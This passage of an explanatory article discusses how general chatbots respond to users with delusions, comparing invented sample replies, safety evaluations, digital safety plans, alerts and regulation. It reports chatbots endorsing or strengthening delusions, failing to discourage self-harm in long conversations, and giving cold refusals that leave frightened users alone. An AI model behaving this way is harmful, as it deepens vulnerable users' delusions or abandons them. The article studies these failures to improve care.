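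The first result is the most striking, since it means failures fell from 73% to 8%. The clinicians saw a much smaller improvement, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which did badly in most independent tests. The measures used different conversations and standards, so their results needn't match. But OpenAI didn't give the percentages behind the clinicians' 39%, so we can't tell how many undesirable replies remained.

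The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable in only 71 to 77% of cases. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time. So a model that follows OpenAI's rules 92% of the time is following one reasonable view of good practice, which many clinicians would dispute in particular cases.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published with the same update, describes a narrower test. A language model grades each reply to a user who may have an isolated delusion, psychosis or mania, and the reply passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid. The test is a sensible minimum, but a cold refusal could pass it as easily as a helpful answer.

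OpenAI also estimated that its latest models at the time stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, in a test that focused on self-harm and suicide. In the independent DelusionEval test, the later GPT-5.4 often failed to discourage self-harm, especially after a long conversation history. A reply can avoid giving dangerous help and still fail to discourage someone, so the two results conflict less than they seem to, and they depend heavily on what each test counts as success.

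Nicholls and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues that found severe "reality distortion potential" in conversations with Anthropic's Claude about as often as OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania among ChatGPT's weekly users. The phrase describes a risk seen in a conversation. Neither this finding nor OpenAI's figures show what happened to users afterwards, which matters most.

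### Four replies to the same message

Suppose Martin writes to a general assistant at three in the morning: "The white van is back. They're waiting for me to come out." The four replies below are invented.

| Reply | Example | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse | "Keep the lights off and write down the number plate." | Martin feels believed and keeps talking | It confirms the danger and gives him a new defence |
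| Confront | "Nobody is waiting for you. It's just a van." | It is clear and may help someone who already has doubts | The assistant can't know this, and Martin may stop listening |
| Refuse | "I can't discuss this. Please contact a mental health professional." | It can't add to the delusion | It leaves him alone and frightened, perhaps to try another chatbot |
| Examine | "That sounds frightening. I can't see your street, so I don't know why the van is there. What else could explain it?" | It is honest and takes his fear seriously | It may start a long conversation about the van, with nobody to help him test the answer |

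The case for endorsing is the weakest. The other three are harder to rank because the right choice depends on how firmly Martin believes in the danger and what he might do next. If he were about to run outside with a knife, exploring other reasons for the van would waste time, and the assistant should urge him to put the knife down and get emergency help.

OpenAI's example of a good answer mixes several of these approaches. The imagined user says that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply first takes the fear seriously, then states, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." This is gentle confrontation. The reply then explains that stress can make ordinary things feel hostile, offers a grounding exercise of naming things the person can see, touch and hear, and suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a crisis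 line.

A good argument for being this direct is that a chatbot hasn't had months to build trust and may get only one chance to say something true. The model also isn't claiming to know more than it does when it says that aircraft can't steal thoughts, since that is impossible, whereas a van could contain someone who means harm. A therapist would probably ask more questions first, but can wait because they will see the patient again next week.

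The ending is less convincing. After suggesting that the user turn to other people, the reply ends with "Let's keep talking" and a question about which part feels most frightening. This is kind, and a person in a panic may need company for a few minutes, but it also gives someone who has already sent many messages a reason to send more. It might be better to end by asking whether anyone could be with the user now and helping them write a message to that person.

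Carlbring and Andersson use clinical principles to arrive at a similar pattern. They recommend acknowledging the distress, offering explanations that don't depend on the delusion, helping the person feel calmer and encouraging contact with other people. They describe therapy as a balance of support and gentle confrontation, so they wouldn't object to some disagreement. Their safer reply comes from a short written example, and nobody has tested whether it leaves real users less convinced of their delusions or less afraid than the alternatives.

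The best response to Martin's message seems to be a short reply that examines what he said and then steers him towards another person. This begins as a therapist would, but is not a substitute for the rest of the therapy.

### Plans, time limits and alerts

Better replies address only the words. Clinicians have also proposed ways of giving everyday AI use some of the structure that therapy has.

Morrin and colleagues recommend that clinical teams routinely ask patients about their AI use and agree digital safety plans with them. They suggest a digital advance statement, in which a patient records, while well, how the AI should behave if the illness returns. This builds on the relapse plans many patients already have, which list their early warning signs and what helps.

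Martin and Anna might write rules for the assistant together. If he mentions the men outside after midnight, the assistant should ask how he has slept, remind him of the walks he has taken safely and suggest that he ring his sister. It shouldn't discuss who the men are or help him watch the street. Because Martin chose these rules himself, he may accept them more readily than a warning from a company.

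The instructions would fail if he deleted them or opened another app just when he needed them, or if he decided that the men had written them. A plan that his sister and Anna know about would be more reliable than one that exists only in the chatbot's settings.

Time limits are simpler. OpenAI has added reminders to take a break in long sessions, and Morrin and colleagues propose "reflective check-ins", which could prompt users to consider how the conversation is affecting them. A reminder is easy to dismiss, especially for someone who is manic and feels no need for sleep. A hard limit would end the session more reliably, but it could cut off a frightened person who has nobody else to talk to. No trial has tested either approach in people with delusions.

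Companies can also change the system without asking the user to do anything. OpenAI now moves some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. Carlbring and Andersson want software to detect signs of psychosis and switch to more careful responses. They would also remove features that make a chatbot seem conscious or suggest that it has special knowledge of the user. In products made for clinics, they would send worrying conversations to trained staff.

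A general assistant isn't connected to a clinic, so an alert would have to go to someone else, such as a relative the user has named. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify a parent about a teenager's possible self-harm. For adults with delusions, alerts are much harder to justify, partly because the software would often be wrong.

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 63 of the 70 who have such signs and wrongly flag about 1,000 who don't, so only about 6% of its alerts would be right. The false alarms would include novelists, people of unusual faith and people with good reason to think someone is following them.

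A false alarm matters little if it only makes the reply more careful, but a great deal if it sends a message to someone's mother or employer. The contact may also be the wrong person to alert. Laura, the patient in the case study of added headset sessions, had an abusive partner, and an alert to him could have put her in danger.

Privacy matters especially here because many delusions are about surveillance. A man who fears that someone is reading his messages would be right if software were scanning them and reporting to his family. Even if the scan were accurate, discovering it could confirm his fear and stop him seeking help from anyone. Alerts are therefore easiest to justify when the user has chosen them. Martin could choose in advance to have alerts sent to his sister, decide what she would see, and agree with her on what she would do if one arrived at three in the morning.

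### Rules for treatments and rules for chatbots

Regulators mostly look at what a product is for. gameChange's makers presented it as a treatment, so it had a European safety mark as a class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. THRIVE needed a notice of no objection from Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, before its trial could begin. Both programs use scripts that experts can check line by line.

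A general assistant can have unscripted conversations about a person's delusion for hours without going through this process, as long as its developer doesn't offer it as a treatment. The same is broadly true in Britain and the European Union, where software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. An AI-voiced avatar sold as a therapy for hearing voices would clearly count as a device, but ChatGPT generally would not, even when answering the same patient.

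The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and it bans systems that exploit a person's disability in ways likely to cause serious harm. The first rule offers limited protection to someone who knows he is talking to an AI and believes it has chosen him. The second may be hard to apply to a chatbot that strengthens a delusion without being designed to.

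In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates software intended to treat an illness. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI, the agency had not authorised any. Some states have their own rules. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and Nevada forbids companies from claiming that an AI can provide mental health care.

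Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law also bars those professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients, though they may use it for paperwork and other support. Read literally, this would prevent a therapist from using an AI-voiced avatar even while sitting beside the patient, ready to stop it. The same patient could still discuss the voice they hear with a general assistant at home, as long as nobody had advertised it as therapy.
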